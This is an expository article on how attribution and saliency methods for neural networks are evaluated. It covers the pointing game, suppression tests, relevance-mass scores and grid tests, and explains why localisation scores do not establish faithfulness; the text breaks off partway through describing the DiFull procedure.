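# Pointing games and suppression tests for attributions: do they show which inputs drive a model's prediction?

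## What does it mean to say that an input drives a prediction?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a heart trace, into a prediction. A large neural network does this using millions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly, so people often use attribution methods to explain its predictions. An attribution gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a time step) a score meant to measure how much that part mattered to one prediction. Scores arranged in the shape of the input, usually an image, form a saliency map, often shown as a heatmap over a photograph.

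Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which often disagree, so people need a way to judge the scores. Two tests are common. In the pointing game, an evaluator checks whether the highest-scored point falls on the object that a person has marked in the image. In a suppression test, the evaluator blanks out parts of the input according to their scores and records how the model's output changes. People cite both tests as evidence that an attribution has found the inputs that drive the prediction, but "drive the prediction" can mean several things.

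### Attributions and the methods that produce them

A toy credit model computes a score as twice the applicant's income plus the number of years at the current address, and ignores the house number. For an applicant with income 1 (in some unit), 3 years at the address and house number 5, the score is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. One attribution for this prediction is (2, 1, 0), the amount the score rises per unit of each input. Another is (2, 3, 0), the number of points each input adds compared with an applicant whose inputs are all zero. Both describe the model correctly and assign zero to the house number, but income matters more in the first, while years at the address matter more in the second.

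The vector (2, 1, 0) is what the gradient method returns, and (2, 3, 0) is gradient times input. The methods that matter most for the two tests are these:

| Method | How it scores a part of the input |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the output with respect to that part, at the given input |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies that slope by the part's value, or by its distance from a reference input |
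| Integrated gradients | Multiplies the distance from a reference input by the average slope along the straight line between the two |
| Grad-CAM | Combines an image network's internal feature maps with gradient information into a coarse map |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Passes the output score backwards through the network, sharing it out by activations and connection weights |
| Occlusion | Covers one region at a time and records the fall in the output |
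| LIME | Perturbs the input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs |
| SHAP | Estimates Shapley values: the average change in output when the part joins a set of other parts |

*Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) divides attribution methods for images into those that use the model's internals (the gradient methods, Grad-CAM, relevance propagation) and those that only alter the input and measure how the predictions change (occlusion, LIME). *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies the word "attribution" to training examples and components inside the network as well as to input features. The pointing game and suppression tests concern only attribution to input features.

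Different attribution methods can produce different maps for the same prediction. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, ran several methods on ten images of a handwritten zero, five of which a small network classified with great confidence. On those five, the plain gradient and gradient times input almost vanished, because the output had saturated and small changes to the input could not move it. Integrated gradients still highlighted the digit, since it also adds up gradients along the path from a blank reference image. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Each method depends on a decision about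 what it means for an input to be absent, or what to compare the input with, and the heatmap doesn't show that decision.

### Sensible, associated or causal

Suppose a mammography classifier reports cancer and the saliency map highlights one patch of tissue. A radiologist may find this sensible because the patch looks like a tumour. Tissue of this kind may also be more common in patients with cancer, and the classifier's output might fall if the pixels in the patch were different. People often confuse these three claims, but each can be true without the others, and only the third is causal.

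An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it looks to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They illustrate the difference with an invented system whose heatmap marks random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because the more convincing heatmaps accompany the right answers, but the marked words would have had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

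For images, evaluators often measure localisation, which is close to plausibility and describes how well the attribution coincides with the region that a person marked as the right one. Sakowicz mentions a well-known classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them. For that classifier, an attribution that highlights the snow is faithful but scores badly on localisation, while one that highlights the wolf scores well despite being unfaithful. Localisation is easier to measure than faithfulness because the marked region serves as an answer key, whereas faithfulness has no answer key on ordinary data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, which researchers approach through proxies whose results can vary by task or model.

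An input can be statistically associated with a model's output without the model using it, and a model can use an input that isn't associated with its output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the simplest case of an input that is associated but unused. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1, and in the data x2 is always an exact copy of x1. In the data, x2 predicts the output perfectly, yet overwriting x2 doesn't change the output. If both inputs are 1, and the data are half ones and half zeros, a version of SHAP that fills in missing inputs with what the known ones imply still gives x2 a score of 1/4. A version that fills them in independently gives it 0, which is the right score for someone who wants to know what drives a given model's output. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe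 this as a choice between two legitimate aims, and hold that credit scoring and biological discovery call for different answers.

Conversely, a model can use an input that has no association with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) calls such inputs suppressor variables (the name is unrelated to suppression tests). For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, even though age alone does not help predict who is ill. The paper gives a linear example in which Y is the label, X2 is an unrelated nuisance variable, and the measurement is X1 = Y − X2. The best linear model is f = x1 + x2, which recovers Y exactly.

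This model also shows why a causal claim about a model is not a causal claim about the world. Suppose Y = 1 and X2 = 3, so that X1 = −2 and the output is 1. If we overwrite x2 with 0 and leave x1 alone, the output drops to −2. But if the nuisance itself had been 0, the measurement X1 would have been 1 instead of −2, and the model would still have returned 1. So, with Y unchanged in both cases, x2 drives the prediction if we edit the input but not if we change the nuisance that the input measures.

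Janzing and colleagues give separate names to the true features of the object and the values that someone plugs into the algorithm. The plugged-in values trivially cause the output, because the algorithm computes the output from them. We can say this without knowing how, for example, blood pressure depends on age. Sarpong and Commey sound more sceptical, and warn that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be read as causal only under strong assumptions about how the data arose. That warning matters for anyone who reads a heatmap as advice about treating patients, but much less for claims about what happens when someone overwrites pixels, because one can test those claims directly by overwriting the pixels.

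### Needed and sufficient inputs

Even if we only consider edits to the input, "drives" has at least two meanings. Both are defined for a given model, input, and replacement value for each part of the input, such as zero. A set of parts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when every other part is replaced. A set is necessary if the prediction changes when only that set is replaced. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines both terms this way for image classifiers, and also requires the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the definition.

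Two functions of two inputs are enough to show that the notions differ. One function returns the larger input and the other returns the smaller, and both inputs equal 1.

| x1, x2 | max(x1, x2) | min(x1, x2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 (the original input) | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

When we zero either input to the maximum, the other keeps the output at 1, so each input is sufficient alone and neither is needed. Zeroing either input to the minimum lowers the output to 0, so both inputs are needed and neither is sufficient alone.

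The maximum is an example of overdetermination, an old puzzle in the study of causation. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) illustrates it with two arsonists who each drop a match. Either match alone would have started the fire, so removing one person would not have prevented it, yet nobody would conclude that the arsonists played no part. One standard solution is to allow other conditions to be changed before testing a cause. If x2 is first set to 0, the output depends on x1. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes the same problem in neural networks, where switching off one of two components that do the same job leaves the output unchanged, so an experimenter who tests components one at a time will miss both. Neighbouring pixels are an obvious candidate for this problem, since they tend to carry much the same information.

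A single score per input cannot capture this distinction. The Shapley value of x1, with zero as the replacement, averages what x1 adds when x2 is absent and what it adds when x2 is present. These are 1 and 0 for the maximum and 0 and 1 for the minimum, so both average to 1/2. The same holds for x2, so the two models receive the same attribution, (1/2, 1/2), even though every statement about need and sufficiency is reversed between them. Integrated gradients is hard to apply here because its path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the kink, where neither function has a gradient. The natural fix is to split the credit evenly, which again gives 1/2 each. Occluding one input at a time does distinguish the models, giving (0, 0) for the maximum and (1, 1) for the minimum, but the scores for the maximum imply that neither input mattered.

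*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) shows that Shapley values lean towards sufficiency, since each one measures how much an input adds, on average, to the sufficiency of a random set of other inputs. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and two co-authors (2020) examined models trained on income and credit data and found that the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the three datasets, they found more ways to flip a prediction by changing features outside the top three than by changing the top three. Users would not expect this from a list of the most important features, though there may be more features outside the top three, which could explain part of the result.

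In real image classifiers, unlike the toy functions, adding pixels to a sufficient set can make it insufficient. Kelly and Chockler took a photograph that ResNet50, a standard network, classifies as a ladybug, and found a small set of pixels that is sufficient for that label when everything else is masked. Uncovering a few more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt. Whether a set is sufficient therefore depends on exactly which pixels it contains and what background replaces the rest. It also depends on whether the pixels must preserve only the label or the model's confidence too. In a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient pixels kept the label, but the confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.04.

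"Needed" can also be defined more or less strictly. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a stricter standard, under which removing the set must bring the output down to what the model returns on average with no information about the input. If the model averages two inputs, (x1 + x2)/2, and both are again 1, zeroing x1 lowers the output from 1 to 1/2. That makes x1 needed if any change counts, but not by the stricter standard, which requires the output to fall to 0, the value for the blank input.

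Everything so far has assumed that the replacement value is zero. If it is 2 instead, replacing either input changes the maximum, since max(2, 1) = 2, but leaves the minimum alone, since min(2, 1) = 1. Each input is now necessary for the maximum but not for the minimum, the reverse of the earlier result, although the models and the original input are the same. "The important inputs" therefore has no single meaning until someone states the intervention: which parts change, what replaces them, what the remaining parts do meanwhile, and how large a change in the output counts. Watson and colleagues build part of this into their definitions, which measure necessity and sufficiency only relative to a declared context, the distribution that supplies the comparison inputs.

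The pointing game doesn't intervene on the input; it measures localisation. Suppression tests do intervene, with one version for each of the two notions. In a keep-only test, the evaluator keeps the highest-scored parts and blanks the rest to see whether those parts suffice. In a removal test, the evaluator blanks the highest-scored parts and keeps the rest to see whether those parts are needed. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses both as separate measures of an attribution's quality, and the toy functions show why one test can't substitute for the other. If the evaluator can keep or remove one input, with zero as the replacement, every attribution on the maximum passes the keep-only test and fails the removal test, whichever input it ranks first. On the minimum, the results are reversed.

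## How is the pointing game played and scored?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to compare attribution methods on crowded photographs. An evaluator needs a trained image classifier and a set of images in which people have marked where the objects are. The procedure is:

1. Pick an image and one category of object that it contains, such as "dog".
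2. Run the attribution method on the classifier's output for "dog" and find the highest-scored point of the map.
3. Count a hit if the point lies on any marked dog, and a miss if it doesn't.
4. Repeat for every other category in the image, and for every image.
5. Compute hits / (hits + misses) for each category, then average these accuracies over the categories.

The category in step 1 comes from the human labels, even if the classifier didn't recognise the dog, because Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare maps rather than classifiers. An image with a dog and a sofa gives two rounds, so a method that returns nearly the same map for every category will tend to lose one of them. The 40,137 test images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object categories, required about 116,000 maps, nearly three per image.

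Averaging over categories gives rare objects as much weight as common ones. If a method hits 90 of 100 people and 2 of 10 bicycles, it scores 55%, the mean of 90% and 20%, although it hit 84% of its targets. The average can also be too low on small samples. Sagemüller and Verdier found in *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) that TorchRay, a software library that several later studies used to run the game, gives 0% to any category that doesn't occur in the sample. If 20 of COCO's 80 categories are absent, a perfect method scores 75%. In their runs, Grad-CAM scored 57.1% on the first 1,000 COCO images and 48.9% on the first 100, and they attributed the drop mostly to this rule.

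### The tolerance margin and the difficult subset

Scoring a map by a single point penalizes coarse maps. Class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, produced maps only 7 cells across on the shorter side of a 224-pixel image. Each cell spans about 32 pixels, so its midpoint can lie well outside an object that the cell partly covers. Zhang and colleagues therefore enlarged every marked region by a margin of 15 pixels, about half a cell, to reduce CAM's disadvantage against finer maps. The margin makes the game easier for every method, especially on small objects. For example, a target 30 pixels square grows to 60 pixels square, four times the area.

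Large objects also make the game too easy, since almost any point will hit an object that fills the frame. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported separate scores on a difficult subset. For a given category, this subset contains images in which objects of that category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. Without the second condition, a method could succeed by finding any object in the image, whatever its category.

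The comparison also included a control that uses no attribution and always points at the centre of the image. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so this control does better than one might expect.

### The original experiment

The test images came from COCO and from PASCAL VOC07, an older benchmark that has 4,952 of them. On VOC07, a point counted as a hit if it landed in the object's bounding box, the rectangle drawn around it, while on COCO it had to land within the object's outline. The three networks were CNN-S (an improved version of the early network AlexNet), VGG16 and GoogleNet. Zhang and colleagues started with versions trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and retrained only the output layer for the new categories.

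Their own method, excitation backprop, starts with the output for one category and passes credit backwards through the network. It divides each neuron's credit among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their activation times the connection weight, and ignores negative weights. The contrastive version also computes a map for the opposite output, such as "not elephant", subtracts it from the map for "elephant", and keeps only the positive values. The subtraction cancels the credit that both outputs give to the same neurons.

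The scores below are mean accuracies in percent, first for all images and then for the difficult subset. Pointing at the image centre scores 69.5 / 42.6 on VOC07 and 27.7 / 19.4 on COCO, regardless of the network. Deconvolution is another method that passes a signal backwards and discards its negative values.

| Method | VOC07, CNN-S | VOC07, VGG16 | VOC07, GoogleNet | COCO, GoogleNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
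| Gradient | 78.6 / 59.8 | 76.0 / 56.8 | 79.3 / 61.4 | 42.6 / 36.3 |
| Deconvolution | 73.1 / 45.9 | 75.5 / 52.8 | 74.3 / 49.4 | 35.7 / 27.9 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 68.1 / 41.3 | – | 72.8 / 50.2 | 40.2 / 32.7 |
| CAM | – | – | 80.8 / 61.9 | 41.6 / 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop | 73.7 / 52.9 | 76.9 / 55.1 | 79.3 / 60.4 | 43.6 / 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 78.7 / 61.7 | 80.0 / 66.8 | 85.1 / 72.3 | 53.8 / 48.3 |

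A score of 70% on VOC07 is hardly better than the baseline of always pointing at the image centre. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored slightly below this baseline on CNN-S, both on all images and on the difficult subset, but above it on GoogleNet. The contrastive method beat the baseline by about 16 points on all VOC07 images and by 30 on the difficult ones, so the full set shows much less of the difference between a good map and no map. On COCO, where objects are smaller and a hit must fall within the object's outline (plus the margin), the baseline scored only 27.7%.

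In one miss, the contrastive map for "sink" pointed at the tap, because taps and sinks so often appear together. The game counts this as a failure, although the network may well have used the tap.

The contrastive method, which won the pointing game, did badly on a different localisation task. Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw a box round the main object in each of about 50,000 ImageNet images. They kept the points above a threshold, drew the tightest box around them, and counted an error if the overlap with the human's box was less than half of the area that the two boxes covered together. With GoogleNet, the contrastive method had an error rate of 57.0%, against 38.7% for plain excitation backprop. Subtracting the opposite map usually leaves only the most distinctive part of an object. One point on that part is enough for a hit, but a box round it is too small. Lowering the threshold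 could not fix this, since the best setting for the contrastive maps was already zero, which keeps every positive point. The pointing game therefore does not measure whether a map covers the object.

### How scoring details move the result

Between the attribution method and the single point there are several processing steps, and evaluators don't all choose the same ones.

Blurring a map before finding its highest point can turn a miss into a hit. Suppose a row of ten pixels has the scores 0, 5, 6, 5, 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, and the object covers the second to fourth pixels. The highest score is the isolated 9, which is outside the object, so the map misses. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours turns the 6 into 5.3 and the 9 into 3, so the highest point is now on the object and the map scores a hit. Zhang and colleagues blurred the gradient, deconvolution and relevance-propagation maps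 for this reason, using a Gaussian filter whose width was 2% of the image's longer side, and found that it helped slightly.

Some methods cannot be scored without such a step. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, search for the region of a given size that best preserves the class score when the rest of the image is blurred. The resulting mask contains only ones and zeros, so it has no unique highest point. To get one, they added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum with a filter whose width was 9% of the image's shorter side. That is about 20 pixels on a 224-pixel square image, compared with 4.5 for the filter in the 2016 experiment. They used smaller masks for COCO than for VOC07 because COCO's objects are smaller. Their method scored 88.0% with VGG16 on VOC07, the best in their comparison, but that score depends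 on the summing and blurring as well as the masks.

Smoothing can also lower the score. Sagemüller and Verdier, whose method also optimises masks, smoothed the masks at every step and found that strong smoothing pushed the peak towards the edge of the image. A blob in a corner has most of its slope outside the frame, so the optimisation favours it over other smooth shapes. On 100 VOC07 images, one version of the method scored 52.4%, while always pointing at the centre scored 71.4%. Fading out the borders of the finished maps raised the method's score to 76.4%.

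**Choice of layer.** Many methods can produce a map at any layer of the network, and the 2016 experiment used a different layer for each network, chosen on held-out images. The choice of layer can affect the score more than the choice of method. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) measured Grad-CAM at different depths of ResNet50. It scored 90.3% on VOC07 at the last convolutional layer, but at most other layers it scored lower than always pointing at the image centre. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, so every position gets the same weights, and differences between positions come only from the feature maps. In early layers those features respond to dogs and cats alike, so nothing in the map is specific to the category.

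The plain gradient scored higher at a different layer. Fong and colleagues reported 72.3% for ResNet50 on VOC07 with the gradient taken at the input, while Rebuffi and colleagues reported 83.9% at the best layer. A method that can use its best layer has an advantage over one tested at a single layer, so a fair comparison would give every method the same choice of layers.

Fong and colleagues re-ran the older methods in TorchRay, using the original VGG16 network converted to new software. Most scores changed little. On VOC07, the gradient method scored 76.3%, up from 76.0%, and the contrastive method scored 79.9%, down from 80.0%. Deconvolution fell from 75.5% to 67.5%, below the 69.6% scored by always pointing at the image centre. The 2016 experiment had used an improved version of deconvolution and blurred its maps, which may explain the drop.

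Part of an image can count against a category, but some methods ignore the direction of the effect. The method in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) masks regions at random and scores each one by its share of the variation in the output. A region whose removal raises the "dog" score can therefore rank as high as one whose removal lowers it. Fel and colleagues also tested a version that gave each score the sign of the change in output when the region is hidden. On the difficult VOC07 images, this raised accuracy from 75.3% to 82.4% with VGG16 but lowered it from 80.2% to 73.0% with ResNet50. They recommend signs for images with several kinds of object, advice that fits the VGG16 result better than the ResNet50 one.

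**Ties.** The rules above assume that one point has the highest score. KernelSHAP, a way of estimating SHAP values, and LIME usually split an image into patches of similar colour and give each patch one score, so all the pixels in the highest-scoring patch tie. Quantus, a library for evaluating attributions, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object, even if the patch mostly covers background.

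*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measured how much this matters on 565 ImageNet images with pixel-accurate outlines. It reports the usual Quantus score, the expected score when one of the tied pixels is picked at random, and the score after averaging every map over the same grid of 16-by-16-pixel cells. The results here are for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. LRP-γ and AttnLRP are variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. TIBAV, a method for transformers, produces maps made of 16-pixel squares.

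| Method | Tied pixels (median) | Any tied pixel counts | One tied pixel at random | Same 16-pixel grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | 1,031 | 96.1% | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| LIME | 1,104 | 89.7% | 69.3% | 78.6% |
| TIBAV | 256 | 87.8% | 78.4% | 87.8% |
| LRP-γ | 1 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 96.8% |
| AttnLRP | 1 | 85.5% | 85.5% | 92.6% |
| Gradient | 1 | 36.1% | 36.1% | 38.2% |

KernelSHAP scores almost 9 points higher than LRP-γ under the usual rule but lower under both of the others. The maps and the network are the same throughout, so the whole change comes from the scoring. TIBAV's maps already have the common grid's resolution, and their grid score exactly equals their lenient score, which suggests that a cell counts as a hit if any part of it touches the object. The grid therefore gives all methods an allowance that only the coarse ones had before, much as the 15-pixel margin did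 in reverse. Averaging within cells also removes isolated peaks, as blurring does, so the grid is not a neutral correction. Reporting the single-pixel score next to the grid score, as this paper does, at least shows how much of a lead depends on the resolution.

These percentages cannot be compared with the 2016 ones because the 2026 evaluation uses different images and networks, has no margin, and averages over images instead of categories.

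### Scores that use the whole map

The game scores only the highest point in the map and ignores the rest. *CAMERAS* (2021), which introduced a method for sharper maps, suggests that the test took this form because early saliency maps were crude and had little fine detail to measure. A map can pass even if most of its score lies outside the correct box. *G-CAME* (2023), a study of explanations for object detectors, reports that for the older method D-RISE, the highest point lay in the correct box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of the map's total score fell inside it.

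One remedy is to test more points. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses an extended game in which every point above a threshold counts as a hit or a miss, and repeats it at several thresholds. A more common remedy is to drop the threshold and add up the scores themselves. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the marked region:

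share = (sum of the scores inside the region) / (sum of all the scores)

*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced the same ratio for bounding boxes and called it the energy-based pointing game, where "energy" means the summed scores. In the row of ten pixels above, the scores inside the object add up to 5 + 6 + 5 = 16 out of a total of 25, so the ratio is 64%, even though the unblurred map misses in the pointing game.

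The ratio makes sense only if no score is negative, and the method used to ensure this affects the result. *Playing the Network Backward* takes absolute values, so evidence against the category counts as much as evidence for it. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) rescales each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 1. Suppose a map gives 4 to each of three object pixels and 2 to each of seven background pixels. The raw share is 12/26, or 46%. Rescaling turns the 4s into 1s and the 2s into 0s, which raises the share to 100%.

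The share also depends on the size of the object. A uniform map, which carries no information, scores the fraction of the image that the region covers, so a share of 50% is excellent for a bird in the sky but poor for a face that fills the frame. The uniform map is therefore a natural control, as the image centre is for the pointing game. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* compares six CAM methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and finds shares between 47.8% and 52.4%, but without a uniform map for comparison, one can't tell how far any of them is above chance. *SS-CAM* (2020) also found small margins, with its own method ahead on two of three networks. Boxes distort the share further because they contain background, and a map gets full credit for attribution that falls there. *Score-CAM* had already suggested using outlines instead.

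Scoring the whole map instead of only its highest point can reverse a ranking. In the 2026 evaluation on ViT-B/16, KernelSHAP had the highest pointing game score under the usual tie rule, but only 56.5% of its total attribution lay on the object. The paper's proposed method scored 82.5% in the pointing game and had 71.1% of its attribution on the object. However, this ratio doesn't measure how much of the object the map covers. A map that puts all its attribution on one of a dog's whiskers scores 100% and also counts as a hit in the pointing game.

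## Does a hit show that the model used the object?

A pointing game checks whether the highest point of a map lies inside the box a person drew around an object, such as a dog. It doesn't establish that the model relied on the dog or that the attribution method is faithful. People tend to draw one of these conclusions from a hit, but each needs the other as a premise. We can infer that the model relied on the dog if we already know the map is faithful, and we can count the hit in favour of the map if we already know the model relied on the dog.

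Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, make the missing premise explicit. Scoring maps against object boxes assumes that the model uses only what is inside the boxes, but networks also use the surroundings. If we simplify and suppose that the model relied either on the object or on its context, there are four cases:

| The model relied on | The map's peak is on | Result in the game | Is the peak faithful? |
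| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The object | The object | Hit | Yes |
| The object | The context | Miss | No |
| The context | The object | Hit | No |
| The context | The context | Miss | Yes |

If the model relied on the object, faithful maps score hits and unfaithful maps miss, as they should. If it relied on the context, the results are reversed.

A small calculation shows what this does to a comparison of methods. Suppose the model relies on the object in a share p of the images and on the context in the rest, and a method's peak lands on whichever the model used with probability q. The expected pointing score is

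score = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If p is 0.9, improving q from 0.8 to 1 raises the score from 74% to 90%. If p is 0.5, every method scores 50%, however faithful it is. If p is 0.3, the same improvement in q lowers the score from 38% to 30%. An object detector that ignores the model and always points at the object scores 100% in all three cases. Real models often use object and context together, so the formula is a simplification, but it shows that we can't use pointing scores to rank methods by faithfulness unless we know something about p.

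### The tap and the sink

In one of the typical failures that Zhang and colleagues presented, the map for "sink" pointed at the tap. They wrote that the network's attention "falsely" went there, and gave a similar case with skis and ski poles. But taps and sinks often appear together, so the network may well have learned to treat a tap as evidence of a sink. The map was right if the network used the tap and wrong if it used the basin, but the game counts a miss in either case. To find out which the network used, one would have to cover each in turn and compare how far the output for "sink" falls.

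Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues interpreted a similar map differently. They trained a classifier on about 18,000 tags from stock photographs, and its map for "father" in a family picture concentrated on the child. They took this as a clue that the classifier's prediction of "father" depends on a child being present. That reading seems sensible, but the map would have counted as a miss in a pointing game with a box around the father.

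The pointing game was introduced as a comparison of "spatial selectiveness" in work on locating objects with classifiers trained without any bounding boxes, not as a test of causes. For that purpose, a peak on the tap is an error when the target is the sink, whatever the network used. The problem arises only when people cite the same score as evidence of faithfulness. Some recent work separates localisation from faithfulness. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) lists the pointing game under localisation accuracy, and lists deletion and insertion curves, which track the output as parts of the image are removed or restored, under faithfulness.

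A better argument for treating hits as evidence about the model is that many attribution methods never see human annotations. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) concede in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that when these methods' scores agree with the annotations, the agreement may well come from the model. I think this is right, because a method that finds small objects much more often than the image-centre control must get the information from somewhere. But a network can contain information about where an object is without using it for the output in question.

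### Models that do without the marked region

One can test how often the premise fails without using any attribution method. Ju and colleagues did so for text. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on multiple-choice reading comprehension, where it reached 65.7% accuracy. They then replaced every question with an empty string. The model gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of those its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A human annotator would surely mark the question as essential, but an attribution that gave it almost no weight could be faithful for many of these predictions.

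Medical images provide similar cases. *Mask of truth* (2024) tested models trained on full chest X-rays after hiding either the lungs or everything except the lungs. The models did well with the lungs hidden, and even better than when they saw only the lungs. For one of the labels, an enlarged heart, some of the evidence may properly lie outside the lungs, but that explanation is much weaker for other labels, including pneumonia and a collapsed lung.

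Such tests need a control, since any black patch might disturb a model. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes one for systems that answer questions about X-rays. On 452 images, the researchers blacked out the box that a radiologist had drawn and measured the share of correct "yes" answers that changed. They then did the same with a rectangle of the same size elsewhere in the image and subtracted the second share from the first. If, for example, 30% of answers changed when the box was hidden and 25% when the other rectangle was, the difference would be 5 points. Most of the effect would then have little to do with what was in the box, and a pointing score for that system would be very hard to interpret.

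### A higher pointing score without a clear gain in faithfulness

Some researchers train models to produce better-looking maps and cite higher localisation as a sign that the explanations have improved. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) examines one such technique, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. The technique crops or flips each training image and computes a Grad-CAM map for both versions. An extra term in the training objective encourages the altered image's map to match the original map after the same crop or flip, and to differ from the maps of other images. The training never uses the tumour outlines.

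Akter and colleagues applied it to 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients, each showing one of three kinds of tumour that radiologists had outlined. They trained ResNet-50 networks with and without the extra term, using five folds (five different splits into training and test data) and keeping all of a patient's slices in the same fold. The averages over the five folds were:

| Measure | Better if | Standard training | With the extra term |
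| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification accuracy | Higher | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | Higher | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map's total score inside the tumour | Higher | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Area under the insertion curve | Higher | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Area under the deletion curve | Lower | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (IROF) | Higher | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation measures improved for all three kinds of tumour. On the three suppression measures, the model with the new training did better on insertion, the standard model did better on deletion, and the score didn't change on the third, which removes whole regions of the image in order of their average score. Akter and colleagues conclude that the localisation gain is real on this benchmark but isn't evidence of a general gain in faithfulness.

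The suppression results are weak evidence in either direction. The differences of 0.05 are smaller than the standard deviations across folds, which were 0.06 or 0.07, and Akter and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from small differences. The comparison is also between two networks, not two methods on one network. A network that stays more confident on partly blanked images will have a larger area under both curves, whatever its maps look like. Both areas rose by 0.05 here, as one would expect from such a change in the network. The deletion result alone is therefore not a good reason to think the new maps are worse, though we still can't infer from their localisation that they are faithful.

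Both networks classified pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, but their pointing scores for these tumours were below 13%. An earlier study of the same dataset, *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, suggests a reason. It reports high accuracy at telling the tumour types apart without any information about the tumour itself, probably because radiologists had chosen which slice to include for each patient, and their choice revealed the type. If the networks used such cues, a faithful map would point outside the tumour, and some of the maps scored as misses would be correct. Akter and colleagues don't claim that this happened, because their experiment can't show whether features outside the tumour contributed.

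The study covers one dataset, one architecture, one attribution method and one random seed, so the folds show how results vary between groups of patients but not between training runs. The random crops could keep as little as 8% of an image, which may remove relevant anatomy. Akter and colleagues also didn't measure the consistency of the maps, which the extra term is meant to increase. This one case is enough to show that a pointing score can rise without better results on suppression tests, but not how often this happens.

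### Grids that control what can influence the output

Evaluators can avoid having to ask whether a model relied on the object by building images, or even networks, in which it is clear what could have mattered. *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021) took a step toward this with a test that later work calls the grid pointing game. The evaluator joins photographs of different classes into one image, in a three-by-three grid in the original version. The network must classify each photograph confidently when shown alone, because otherwise there is no reason to expect the attribution map to pick it out. The score for each class is the share of the map's positive attribution that falls inside the photograph of that class. Despite its name, the test therefore scores the whole map, as relevance mass accuracy does. A perfect map scores 1, while a uniform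 one scores 1/9 on a three-by-three grid and 1/4 on a two-by-two grid.

The grid mostly avoids the tap problem, because a tap and a sink from the same photograph lie in the same cell, and attribution to either counts as correct. But the network still processes the whole grid and averages its evidence for each class over all positions, so photographs in other cells can affect the output. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network classifies each photograph correctly on its own, but in the grid, features of one dog influence the score for the other breed. An attribution that marks both dogs loses points, although it may be faithful.

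Their solution, called DiFull, is to cut the connections:

1. Pass each photograph in the grid through the network's convolutional layers separately.
2. Give each photograph its own classification head, the final part of the network that turns features into class scores.
3. Compute the attribution for one head's output.
4. Measure how much of the positive attribution falls in that head's photograph.

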